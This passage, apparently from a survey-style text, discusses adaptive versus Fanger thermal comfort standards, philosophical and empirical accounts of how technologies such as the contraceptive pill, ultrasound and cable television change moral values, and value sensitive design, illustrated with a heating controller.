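| Adaptive model, comfortable temperature | 21.5°C | 27.1°C |
| Adaptive model, acceptable range | 18.0–25.0°C | 23.6–30.6°C |
| ISO 7730, typical office | 20–24°C | 23–26°C |

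The two approaches differ little in the cool month, but in the hot month the adaptive model's ideal temperature is above the ISO range.

### Sealed buildings and opening windows

That difference can decide whether a building gets air conditioning. Suppose an architect proposes an office with shutters and opening windows, and a simulation predicts that it will reach 28°C in the hot month. An engineer who applies the adaptive model can approve the design. An engineer who applies the ISO range has to reject it or add mechanical cooling, and then it usually makes sense to seal the windows to keep the cold air in. Brager and de Dear complained in 2000 that engineers often had to veto natural ventilation because the standards of the time did not distinguish naturally ventilated buildings from air-conditioned ones.

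ASHRAE's Standard 55 has allowed both methods since 2004. It accepts a predicted mean vote between −0.5 and +0.5, and permits warmer rooms if fans keep the air moving. Designers may use the adaptive method only if occupants can open windows and adjust their clothing, no heating or mechanical cooling is running, and the average outdoor temperature is between 10°C and 33.5°C. European and Chinese standards also include adaptive methods. The European equation calculates the comfortable indoor temperature as 0.33 × the average outdoor temperature + 18.8, with recent days weighted more heavily in the average. For an outdoor average of 30°C, it gives 28.7°C.

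Fanger's formula is still among the most widely used measures of comfort, although *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) describes its performance as contested. Engineers can use the formula for an operating theatre or a windowless shop, and to calculate the effect of a thicker jumper or a cold wall. The adaptive equation, by contrast, has only one input, so it cannot distinguish a humid room from a dry one.

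### Did air conditioning create the need for itself?

Shove argues that air conditioning and the standard of comfort shaped each other. Engineers needed a target to design for, and researchers supplied one by looking for conditions that would satisfy most people. Manufacturers could then sell equipment that met the target. As steady indoor temperatures became normal, people dressed for them all year, and builders left out the porches and shutters that had once kept rooms cool. Both changes made it harder to manage without air conditioning.

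The history of the American standard fits this account. According to Brager and de Dear, the standard was originally meant to help the air-conditioning industry create artificial climates in controlled spaces, and engineers later applied it to buildings of every kind. The accuracy of Fanger's formula in air-conditioned offices is weaker evidence of a universal preference than it seems, because those offices resemble the chambers in which he developed it and their occupants have had years to get used to such conditions.

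But people may also buy air conditioning because they have always disliked being hot and can now afford it. The chamber experiments support this explanation, since people from the tropics did not choose a warmer room when they could pick any temperature. The field studies suggest it is incomplete. Shove's account covers changes in clothing, architecture and daily routine that neither kind of study was designed to explain, but it does not provide an estimate of how many degrees air conditioning has shifted the temperature people prefer.

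Fanger and his colleague Jørn Toftum replied to the adaptive model in 2002. They proposed keeping the original six-input formula and correcting it for people's expectations. In warm climates, engineers would multiply the predicted vote for a building without air conditioning by an "expectancy factor" between 0.5 and 1. The factor is lowest where the weather is warm all year and few buildings have air conditioning, and close to 1 where air conditioning is common and hot spells are short. Fanger and Toftum also assumed that people slow down in the heat, which reduces the warmth their bodies produce.

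Their correction keeps the physics that the adaptive equation leaves out, but nobody measures the expectancy factor directly. Researchers choose a value that suits the region and makes the predictions fit, so a good fit is only modest evidence that expectations are the cause.

The correction also makes predicted comfort depend on what other buildings are like. Suppose an office with open windows is in a city where air conditioning is rare and the factor is 0.6. If Fanger's formula gives a vote of +1, the corrected vote is +0.6, which predicts that about 12% of the occupants will be dissatisfied. If air conditioning then spreads through the city and the factor rises to 1, the predicted proportion rises to 26%, although the office is no warmer.

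## How technology changes moral values

People who hold a moral value generally expect others to respect it too. By contrast, someone who prefers a cooler office does not usually think that colleagues who like it warm are doing wrong. Philosophers of technology have several theories about how devices, drugs and media change moral values, a process they call techno-moral change. A few social scientists have tried to measure it.

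In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) use "techno-moral change" to mean changes in how people understand what is good and right, and in how they act on that understanding. They take no position on whether right and wrong themselves can change. People's beliefs and conduct can each change without the other, as when a driver wears a seat belt only to silence an alarm.

### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

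The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed a theory of technological mediation, the way technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) treats scripts as the part of mediation that affects action. His account of perception follows the American philosopher Don Ihde, who observed that instruments amplify some aspects of reality and reduce others. For example, an infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye can see of a tree but reveals whether the tree is healthy.

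Verbeek's strongest example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of the fetus's neck, which helps estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. Verbeek argues that the scan therefore presents the fetus to its parents as a matter of health and disease, and as a child whose birth they could prevent if it has the condition. Parents who could once only wait now have to decide whether to have the scan and what to do about the result. If they decline the scan, other people can ask them why.

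The scan clearly gives parents a moral decision to make, but it is harder to show that it changes the values they bring to that decision. Danaher and Sætra expect its effect to depend on what people already believe. The image of a tiny human being will probably strengthen the convictions of someone who thinks the fetus deserves protection, while someone else may see a patient whom doctors can treat, or whose birth they can prevent. Both may have wanted a healthy child all along, in which case the scan did not change that value. There would be better evidence of a change in values if parents who had been through screening came to think it irresponsible to refuse.

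Verbeek thinks a device can have different effects in different settings. He notes that inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter to help people who were hard of hearing or blind, and that users turned them into something else. He also describes how a person who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating instant meals alone. The buyer may never have wanted to eat alone, even though their habits have changed a good deal.

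### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

In 2013 Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, a small display and an Internet connection. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, examined online discussions of Glass to see how people gave new meanings to privacy. They wanted to ease the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Kudina and Verbeek add that the technology may by then have altered the values people use to judge those effects.

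Google promised to put wearers of Google Glass in control of their own data. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) explain in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* that this idea of privacy as control over information was of little use to everyone else. Other people could not tell whether a wearer was filming, so they grew suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms. Some called Glass "the end of privacy as we know it". People discussing Glass connected privacy with being able to develop an identity, with having one's past forgotten, and with the polite inattention that strangers normally show each other in public.

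These discussions are good evidence that Glass led people to voice new concerns, but weaker evidence that they had acquired a new value. People may always have objected to strangers filming them over dinner, but had little reason to say so when cameras were easy to spot. People who join such discussions are also unlikely to be typical, and what they write doesn't show how they treat someone wearing Glass in a restaurant.

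### Ventilators and moral routines

Another Dutch philosopher, Tsjalling Swierstra, argues that people follow most moral rules as routines they take for granted, which he calls "cold" morality. A new technology can disrupt these routines and start a debate, or "hot" ethics, in which people have to defend what they used to assume. Before a technology arrives, Swierstra and his colleagues also write scenarios of the debates it might start.

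The mechanical ventilator disrupted a routine few people had thought about by letting hospitals keep a body alive after the brain had stopped functioning. Hospitals could then preserve organs that would previously have been lost. Danaher and Sætra recount that this raised the question of whether doctors should keep bodies alive for donation. Most ethicists eventually agreed that they could, preferably with the patient's prior consent, and a new definition of death, brain death, came into use.

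*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that the concept of brain death was itself an important part of the moral change that followed the introduction of ventilators. Ventilators created patients who did not fit the old definition of death, but the moral implications became clear only as people worked out what to call these patients. Doctors presumably wanted to save lives and respect the dead both before and after, but the norm about how to treat these patients changed.

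### Danaher and Sætra's six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra sort the ways in which technology can change morality into six mechanisms.

| What the technology changes | Example | Possible moral effect |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators keep organs alive after brain death | Doctors may keep a body going for organ donation |
| The costs of a decision | Contraception reduces the risk of pregnancy | Sex before marriage becomes acceptable |
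| Who can form relationships | The Internet connects distant people | People extend moral concern to those far away |
| Expectations within relationships | Phones and email make staff reachable at any hour | A duty to reply, or a right to switch off |
| The balance of power | Citizens can film the police | Officials face stronger demands for openness |
| Perception | Ultrasound shows the fetus | Parents see it as a possible patient |

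Several mechanisms can operate at once. A smartphone lets people film a concert, makes it easier to insult a stranger, and takes away the excuse of having been out when someone called. One technology can also affect two groups in opposite ways. A gay teenager in a conservative village can use the Internet to find friends elsewhere, but a girl in a strict religious community is more likely to be photographed breaking its rules.

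Many of these effects could occur even if nobody's ends changed. Danaher and Sætra cite the sociologist Stephen Barley's research on American car dealers. In the showroom, salespeople lied and used theatrical tricks to get customers to buy that day. When customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, salespeople became more honest. They may have come to value honesty, but a simpler explanation is that lying no longer helped them sell cars. A researcher could test this by observing how the same salespeople treat customers who know nothing about prices.

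The classification is more useful for deciding where to look for changes in values than for predicting what those changes will be. For example, Danaher and Sætra think that fake images and biased news feeds make the truth harder to find. People could respond by giving up on truth and seeking reassurance or a sense of belonging, or by valuing truth more because it is scarce, and the theory is consistent with both responses.

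### Dewey's three senses of value

Van de Poel and Kudina try to explain in more detail how new technologies change values. Their account is pragmatist, meaning it treats values as tools that people make, test and revise. It builds on the work of John Dewey, who used "value" in three senses.

Dewey sometimes used the word "value" for an immediate reaction, such as enjoying a meal or disliking the sight of a stranger's camera. He thought there was little to say about these reactions, because they simply occur. But he also wrote that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability". People who ask that question may reach a judgement and act on it, and a value in this second sense is the good that they bring about. Finally, he used the word for general ideas, such as health or justice, that people carry over from past judgements to new situations. Van de Poel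 and Kudina reserve the word for these general ideas, and add that a society must share them to some extent.

On their account, change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They then start an inquiry, in which they use their existing values to identify the problem, try a solution and see whether the unease goes away. If it doesn't, they try something else and may revise the values as well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, privacy was a reason for contact-tracing apps to store information on people's phones and not in a central database.

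Technology therefore changes values indirectly. It creates situations that make people uneasy, and people change their values while trying to deal with them. The account also concerns standards more than desires. After an inquiry, someone may want something as much as before but change their mind about whether it is right to take it.

### Dynamism, adaptation and emergence

Van de Poel and Kudina use a story about lunch to illustrate three kinds of value change. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants to eat them all but believes in sharing. She decides to take three, because she is hungrier than Bob and would have been content with one slice in his place. Jane has reinterpreted justice for this one lunch, a kind of change that Van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism.

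If Jane and many other people keep reaching similar conclusions about other goods, justice may come to mean distribution according to need instead of equal shares, a lasting change called value adaptation. In value emergence, a new value appears. Suppose a society has no idea of justice, and whoever has food keeps it. The people who go without get angry, and some of them discover that sharing works better, since anyone may be unlucky next time. If sharing spreads and people begin to apply it to other things, justice has emerged as a value in that society.

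The debate about Google Glass counts as value dynamism if the new meanings of privacy applied only to Glass, and as adaptation if they spread to discussions of digital technology in general. Van de Poel and Kudina's main example of adaptation is the right to be forgotten. Early enthusiasts valued the Internet for preserving everything. Later, a teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photograph showing alcohol bottles, and an employer who searched for a former prisoner's name could find a prison term served long ago as the first result. In 2014, after a Spanish man's case against Google, Europeans gained a right to have some of this material removed.

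Van de Poel and Kudina use sustainability as their example of the emergence of a new value. The word dates from 1713, when Germans used it to discuss replanting forests, and Plato had already worried about the effects of farming and mining. But they argue that sustainability became a widely shared value only in the twentieth century, after pesticides had killed wildlife and industrial damage had become a global problem. The United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987 made it prominent in public debate.

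It is often unclear which kind of change has occurred. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the right to be forgotten could be an example of any of the three, since a 1974 British law already allowed some offenders to leave their convictions behind. The uncertainty matters more for the claim that technology creates new values than for explaining how the right came about, because a critic can usually find an older value that resembles the new one.

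### Schwartz's ten universal values

According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, no value can be new. He identifies ten basic values, including security, achievement and tradition, and holds that people everywhere have all ten because they face the same challenges: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with others, and keeping their groups alive. In his view, only the relative importance of these values can change. One of the ten, universalism, includes protecting nature, so the rise of sustainability could be a case of people giving universalism more weight.

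A change in the weights of existing values can have large effects, even if no new values are acquired. In an invented example, a country scores coal at 9 for cheap energy and 2 for protecting nature, and wind power at 6 and 8 on the same values. If cheap energy has a weight of 0.8 and nature 0.2, coal scores higher overall, by 7.6 to 6.4. If the weights become equal, wind scores higher, by 7 to 5.5, and the country closes its coal plants.

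In *Modelling Value Change*, De Wildt and van de Poel (2024) object that a theory with a fixed list of values is of limited help in understanding how technology affects values, but they acknowledge that Schwartz's theory arguably has much better empirical support than the pragmatist one. As with goals, part of the disagreement is about how generally to describe a value. Both sides can accept that people in 1990 judged power stations by a standard that few had applied in 1950.

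### A simulation of value change

De Wildt and van de Poel also simulated the pragmatist account with an agent-based model, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and researchers observe the combined result. The agents belong to one society and use technologies to meet its needs, such as energy. They prefer technologies that are acceptable under the society's values, but any technology may cause moral problems, which grow with use. Agents can recognise a problem early if their society has a relevant value; otherwise they notice it only once it is severe.

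Agents can respond by making a value more important temporarily (dynamism), making it more important permanently (adaptation), or trying to invent a better technology. Emergence is the special case in which a value's importance rises from zero. Values that nobody has needed for some time fade away.

For example, a society that values safety and reliability might burn coal and reject nuclear power. Pollution builds up unnoticed until it becomes undeniable, and people begin to value sustainability. Coal becomes less acceptable, so the society develops wind power, and then people complain about the noise of the turbines.

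De Wildt and van de Poel varied six settings in their model across 7,168 runs, including how open a society is to change and how quickly it forgets values. The results supported six of their seven hypotheses. Societies that forgot their values quickly tended to discover problems late and had more severe ones. Open societies coped better with sudden changes in their needs and had fewer recognised problems, but created more new problems and overlooked more of them. Large, rapid shifts in values, which the modellers call moral revolutions, tended to happen when problems had accumulated. The average number of problems was 7,242 before a revolution, compared with 5,549 overall.

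The hypothesis that failed was about lock-in, which here means that a society keeps using a technology it considers unacceptable. De Wildt and van de Poel expected lock-in when values changed and innovation was low. But some of the longer lock-ins occurred in societies that innovated readily and changed their values permanently, because these societies needed time to find technologies that suited their new values. Societies that changed their values only temporarily got out of lock-in quickly but repeatedly returned to it.

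This unexpected result is more informative than some of the successes. For example, it isn't surprising that forgetful societies recognised problems late, because the modellers had assumed that agents need values to recognise them early. De Wildt and van de Poel admit that they often could not tell whether a result came from the pragmatist account or from their other modelling choices, and they did not compare the results with real data. The simulation shows that the account is consistent enough to program and can produce patterns like those historians describe, but not that real societies change in this way.

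### The contraceptive pill

The agents in the simulation share one set of values, which makes it a poor guide to the case that philosophers of techno-moral change discuss most often, the contraceptive pill. Swierstra called the pill a "motor of moral change". When it arrived in the Netherlands around 1963, the prevailing sexual morality was conservative, but many people privately disagreed with it. Within a few decades, sex outside marriage had become widely acceptable.

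The simplest explanation of how the pill liberalised sexual morality is that it made sex less risky. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. Swierstra adds that people could take the dominant norms less seriously, which allowed marginal views to gain acceptance. But van de Poel points out that this explanation assumes people already wanted a more liberal morality. If so, the pill changed their behaviour and the public norm, while their personal values stayed much the same.

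Lower risk also can't be the full explanation, because condoms had been available since the Middle Ages. Van de Poel mentions two other features of the pill. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which often failed, because they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable enough to overcome this objection. Women also took it separately from having sex, and some took it for medical reasons, so using it was less taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were on the pill, and it seems unlikely that all of them wanted a sexual revolution.

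The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's work suggests a different cause, rising prosperity, which has little to do with the pill. He argues that almost everyone values freedom, but that people who face scarcity put material security first. He also argues that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. A society that becomes richer should therefore become more liberal as younger generations replace older ones. This fits the evidence that Dutch people's personal values were already shifting before the pill arrived. If prosperity was the main cause, attitudes should also have changed in rich countries where the pill was hard to get, and older people's attitudes should have changed much less than younger people's.

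The best sign that the pill itself changed what people wanted is that the abortion rate hardly moved, although doctors had reason to expect the pill to reduce it. The Dutch researcher Evert Ketting, whom van de Poel cites, suggests that people came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, and so became less willing to accept an accidental one. In Ketting's account, women had previously ended only highly undesirable pregnancies, but increasingly ended unintended ones too. The pill would then have helped to create a new standard. However, Ketting infers this change from two opposing trends that happened to cancel out, and easier access to abortion could have had the same effect.

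The pill may also have reduced the stigma of having children outside marriage, even though its purpose was to prevent births. Danaher and Sætra describe an argument by the economist Marina Adshade that contraception made sex outside marriage acceptable, and that some unmarried people then had children because they used no contraception or it failed. As these births became more common, she argues, the stigma declined.

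### Is this technological determinism?

Calling the pill a motor invites the objection that the theory is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology determines how society develops. Van de Poel replies that value change has no prime mover, whether technology or class struggle. He argues that technologies cannot act and can only alter the circumstances in which people act. A good explanation must show why the change made sense to the people involved, such as a doctor who wanted fewer abortions. He therefore thinks researchers can explain particular changes but should not expect to find general laws.

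Other work supports this reply. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Steinert et al.) examines four historical episodes of radical moral change and finds several mechanisms, along with some general patterns. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2024) criticises the idea that a whole society moves from one set of values to another. New values may arise among a younger generation or the first users of a technology without displacing old ones, and the values of different groups may diverge. Many Dutch people still hold traditional views about sex, as Swierstra himself notes.

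These replies succeed against determinism, but they make the theory harder to test. If technology can change values, leave them unchanged or divide a society over them, almost any outcome fits the theory. The strongest claims are therefore about single cases, where researchers can trace who changed their minds and why.

### Explaining a change and judging it

Van de Poel distinguishes a descriptive account of a value change, which explains why it happened, from a normative account, which assesses whether it was desirable. A conservative and a liberal can agree on a complete explanation of the sexual revolution but still disagree about whether it was moral decline or moral progress. Someone else may think the change was morally neutral, or be unsure how to judge it.

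Van de Poel also asks whether moral values themselves can change, or only people's opinions about them. Philosophers who identify values with desires can easily accept that values change, but have trouble explaining why some desires are better than others. Realists, who think values exist independently of anyone's mind, can criticise a society's desires but find it hard to see how real values could change. Van de Poel suggests treating a value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable. New technologies give people new experiences, which may give them good reasons to change these beliefs.

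He doubts that the pill changed what was morally acceptable, because he sees no obvious factor that would justify the change. But the pill reduced the risk of pregnancy. Someone who objected to sex before marriage only because it produced children whom nobody could support could consistently think it wrong in 1950 and acceptable in 1970, applying the same value to new circumstances. Someone who objected because the Bible forbade it would have no such reason to reconsider.

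### Laptops in Ethiopia

Researchers studying historical cases can rarely compare people who had a technology with similar people who did not. An aid project that gave laptops to Ethiopian schoolchildren made this possible. The social psychologist Nina Hansen and her collaborators compared 69 children who had used laptops for a year with 76 who had none and 24 whose laptops had broken. The children with working laptops saw themselves as more independent and held more individualist values, but did not value their traditional culture any less.

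*How Modernization Instigates Social Change* (Hansen, Postmes and colleagues, 2014) then tested whether laptops also affected attitudes to gender equality. The researchers questioned children before the laptops arrived and again six months later, which made it easier to rule out pre-existing differences. Children with laptops came to endorse modern values more strongly, especially in rural areas, and this statistically accounted for their greater support for gender equality. They also came to endorse traditional values more strongly.

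This last result counts against the idea that modern values must displace traditional ones. But children who agree more with both kinds of statement may simply have become more willing to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, or may have guessed which answers the people who gave them laptops would like. Hansen and colleagues measured what children said they valued, so their results are more direct evidence about goals than sales figures or hours of use would be. But the results don't show whether boys with laptops did more of the housework, or whether the new attitudes lasted into adulthood.

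### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses repeated surveys of the same women in Indian villages between 2001 and 2003 to compare changes in villages that gained cable television with changes in villages that did not. In an invented example, the share of women who want their next child to be a boy falls from 50% to 38% where cable arrives and from 50% to 46% elsewhere. The estimated effect of cable is the difference between the two falls, 8 percentage points.

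According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), women in villages that gained cable reported more autonomy and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also named fewer situations in which it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. Some effects were as large as those associated with about five more years of education, and rural attitudes moved much closer to urban ones. Women also had fewer children, mainly because they waited longer between births.

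The design assumes that the villages would have changed in similar ways without cable. A village that was growing richer might have attracted both a cable operator and new ideas. Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends do not explain their results, but only about twenty villages gained cable during the surveys. Their 2007 working paper reported that more girls enrolled in school, but the published version, *The Power of TV*, describes the evidence as suggestive and limits it to younger children.

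The question about sons comes closest to measuring an end, because it is about what a woman wants. The answers about wife-beating are more ambiguous. Seeing city life on television may have persuaded women that beating is wrong, or only taught them that educated people disapprove of it. In the second case, they might still privately hold their old view. Longer gaps between births are a change in behaviour, and could reflect a new idea of family life, better information about contraception, or more power to act on wishes that women already had.

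Attitudes can also change while some kinds of behaviour do not. Chung, Gonzalez and Mobariz (2026) found that the expansion of mobile phone access weakened restrictive gender norms, and that more women ran for office and won. But wider access had no effect on whether women went to school or had jobs. Perhaps people's values changed but there were still no jobs for women, or perhaps voters came to accept women as politicians but still did not want their own wives to work.

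### Ploughs and the children of migrants

The longest-term evidence concerns farming. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped ideas about men's and women's work. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did most of it, while women could do more of the farming where people used hoes. Boserup thought societies with ploughs came to regard the home as a woman's natural place.

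Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They combined modern data on employment and attitudes with records of how more than 1,200 ethnic groups traditionally lived. People whose ancestors used the plough were more likely to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, and fewer women among them worked outside the home.

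Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough. The three economists therefore compared places by which crops their soil and climate suited. Ploughs are very useful for growing wheat and barley but less so for sorghum and millet, and a society's views about women could not have affected its climate. The method works only if those crops did not affect gender roles in some other way, for example by making a society richer or easier to tax.

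Alesina and his colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in the United States and Europe. They had grown up under the same laws and in the same labour markets as their neighbours, and few had used a plough. Yet women whose parents came from countries with a history of ploughing were less likely to have jobs. This comes close to meeting Bowles's test for a changed preference, since the difference persists in a new setting. It is better evidence that parents can pass on a norm long after people stop using a tool than that the tool created the norm.

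## Designing for values, and for values that change

Designers have to decide what to build before anyone has lived with it. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a method for taking people's values into account in these decisions. Its founders said less about what to do if those values later change, and other researchers have since proposed ways to prepare for that.

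### Stakeholders and investigations

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as something a person or group considers important in life. The definition covers things as ordinary as morning tea, but they focus on values with moral importance, such as privacy and fairness.

Friedman and colleagues ask designers to identify everyone a product might affect. Direct stakeholders interact with the product or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, often considered doctors, hospitals and insurers but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. In one of Friedman and colleagues' own projects, a large screen in an interior office showed a live view of the plaza outside. The office worker was a direct stakeholder, and the people on camera in the plaza were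 indirect ones. A worker who crossed the plaza at lunchtime would belong to both groups.

The method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them. In conceptual investigations, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what each one means. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn how people understand those values and whether they act on them. In technical investigations, they examine how the product itself affects those values. Blurring the video feed of an office, for instance, gives workers more privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in.

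An interviewer can often find the value behind a preference by asking "why?" more than once. In Friedman and colleagues' example, an older person dislikes a video system that would let her family check on her. She doesn't mind them knowing that she has a visitor, but she doesn't want them to know who it is, because she might have a new friend and that is not their business. A designer who recorded only her dislike of the system would miss the option of building one that shows she has a visitor without identifying the person.

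### From informed consent to a browser sidebar

An early project concerned cookies, small files that websites store on visitors' computers and can use to recognise them later. In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors they were doing so nor asked for their consent. In a poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

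Friedman's team started with the value of informed consent. Drawing on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects, they divided it into five criteria. Someone has to disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user has to understand them. The user must also be capable of consenting, be free from coercion, and have a clear opportunity to accept, refuse, or later withdraw.

The team then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed since 1995. By 1999 the browsers made cookies more visible and gave users more ways to refuse them. But both still accepted all cookies by default, and neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies (those from a company other than the site they are visiting) one at a time.

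Finally, the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and others in green. Users could click on a cookie to learn about it and manage it. While testing their designs, the team realised that people who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention or start answering by rote, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Many people now dismiss cookie banners without reading them, which is the kind of problem this criterion was meant to prevent.

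*Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes this kind of reasoning as a hierarchy. Designers translate a value into norms for a particular setting, then those norms into requirements for the product. They can also work upwards from a requirement by asking what it is for.

The requirements depend on how designers define the value. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need to be able to choose who sees their data and change that choice later. If it means that information should go only where people consider it appropriate, the app needs rules that let a doctor, but not an employer, see medical data.

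Van de Poel also argues that designers shouldn't adopt whatever values stakeholders express, since some people value discrimination. He wants designers and stakeholders to examine together the reasons for each value. This prevents a majority's prejudice from becoming a design requirement, but it requires designers to make a moral argument as well as survey stakeholders.

### Objections to starting from a list

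Friedman and colleagues list 13 values that often matter in system design, including human welfare, trust, courtesy and calmness. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected to classifying values before fieldwork begins. Researchers who arrive with a list may recognise the values on it and miss others that matter locally. In *The value of values*, Halloran, Hornecker and colleagues also criticised work that begins with generic values or assumes that values stay constant. They described three projects in which values emerged and changed while people explored new uses of computers.

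Friedman and colleagues had called their list a heuristic and said it was incomplete. Their cookie project partly supports them, because minimal distraction came out of testing rather than from a list. But a list can direct researchers' attention even when it comes with a warning, so they are safer doing some fieldwork before consulting it.

Another objection concerns the claim that people everywhere hold certain values. Friedman and colleagues made this claim only for some values, and presented it as a finding of psychology and anthropology. They pointed out that Inuit people living in an igloo have conventions that protect some forms of privacy without separate rooms. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Borning, who had co-written the original account, and Michael Muller argued that the method's proponents had overclaimed, and recommended a more pluralistic position. The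 igloo example suggests that designers lose little by accepting this advice, because even if everyone values privacy, a designer still has to find out whether a particular household wants separate rooms.

In *Values as Hypotheses* (2015), JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves objected to the idea that designers first identify values and then apply them. Following Dewey, they proposed using values as hypotheses about what is going on in a situation and what might improve it.

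The cookie project only partly fits this description. The team revised its definition of informed consent, but not its assumption that informed consent was the right value to pursue. If the team had treated that assumption as a hypothesis too, the discovery that frequent requests make people careless might have counted against it. The team might then have preferred to block third-party cookies by default, as some browsers now do.

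### Can an artefact contain a value?

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue that designers cannot embed values in an artefact. In their view, values are things that people regard as important and keep reinterpreting. A program is a set of instructions for a machine, and it can have effects that people care about only in combination with users, owners, institutions and the meanings people give to the results.

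Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a social network's system for distributing advertisements. Researchers placed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology, and fewer women than men saw it. Younger women are valuable customers for other advertisers, so showing them any advertisement cost more. The system held an auction and took account of the price, which was enough to produce the unequal result. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias was not in the code.

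Suppose the designers of Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system, embedded the value of defending Israeli lives in its code, and an enemy then found a tactic that let missiles through. Johnson and Verdicchio also ask whether the value would still be in the code, which would not have changed. People on the other side of the conflict might see the system as an instrument of domination.

Van de Poel can reply by distinguishing embedded values from realised ones. On his account, designers have embedded a value if people who use the product as intended will tend to realise it. A defence system can therefore embody the value of protecting people and still fail to protect them, as a seat belt can in a bad enough crash. Friedman and colleagues take a position between the two. They think a product's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but its effects also depend on what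 people want to do with it. For example, a shared calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes staff more accountable and privacy more difficult.

Part of this dispute is about the word "embed", since everyone involved accepts that both design and social setting matter. In practice, the two views differ in where they lead people to look when something goes wrong. An engineer who found no rule about gender in the advertising code might declare the system fair, but could still change the code to show the advertisement to equal numbers of men and women, if the company accepted the cost. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that redesign can help, but say it must involve more than rewriting code.

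### Five kinds of value change

In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel observed that work on value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change once people adopt a product, and he proposed a classification with five categories. The examples in the middle column below come from his work and from *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023). The heating examples are invented.

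| What changes | Example | Effect on a heating controller |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability becomes a widely shared value | Saving energy becomes an aim in itself, apart from saving money |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a product | Wind-turbine noise affects neighbours' health | Privacy matters once sensors record who is at home |
| Priorities change | Car designers give more weight to the safety of pedestrians | Households put saving energy ahead of comfort |
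| The meaning of a value changes | Google Glass draws attention to privacy in shared spaces | Comfort comes to mean control over the temperature instead of a steady 21°C |
| The requirements change | The European Union bans battery cages for hens | The official standard for the living room falls to 19°C |

This classification only sorts value changes by what a designer might have to alter. Unlike the pragmatist account, it does not explain why values change. Its categories also overlap. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that the car example could also count as a change in requirements, since a safe car would then have to protect bystanders too.

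### Preparing a heating controller for new values

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies for products whose users' values may change. Suppose the manufacturer of the learning controller sells to households that care mainly about comfort, but thinks they may later care more about energy or privacy.

The manufacturer could make the design adaptable, meaning that someone can alter the product itself. If programmers keep the learning software separate from the boiler controls, they can later send out an update that gives more weight to saving energy. Friedman and colleagues describe a similar approach in UrbanSim, a city planning simulation whose programmers kept its components separate so that they could respond to new concerns. But the manufacturer then has to maintain and secure the software for as long as the controllers are in use. It also gains the power to change a home's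 heating in ways the household never wanted.

Flexibility in use lets people use a product in different ways without changing it. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that people can adjust by hand. A household that becomes worried about its energy use can turn the heating down without waiting for an update. But the household has to do this itself and can just as easily turn the heating up, so the manufacturer can't promise the savings that automatic control might achieve.

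A value-robust design is good enough under several sets of values, even if it is not the best under today's. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest scoring each option under every set and choosing the one with the highest average. In this invented example, the manufacturer compares three controllers. The cloud version sends motion-sensor data to the company and scores 9 for comfort, 7 for saving energy and 2 for privacy. A version that keeps the data in the house scores 7, 6 and 8, and a simple timer scores 5, 4 and 10.

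| Weights for comfort, energy and privacy | Cloud version | Local version | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Energy first: 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
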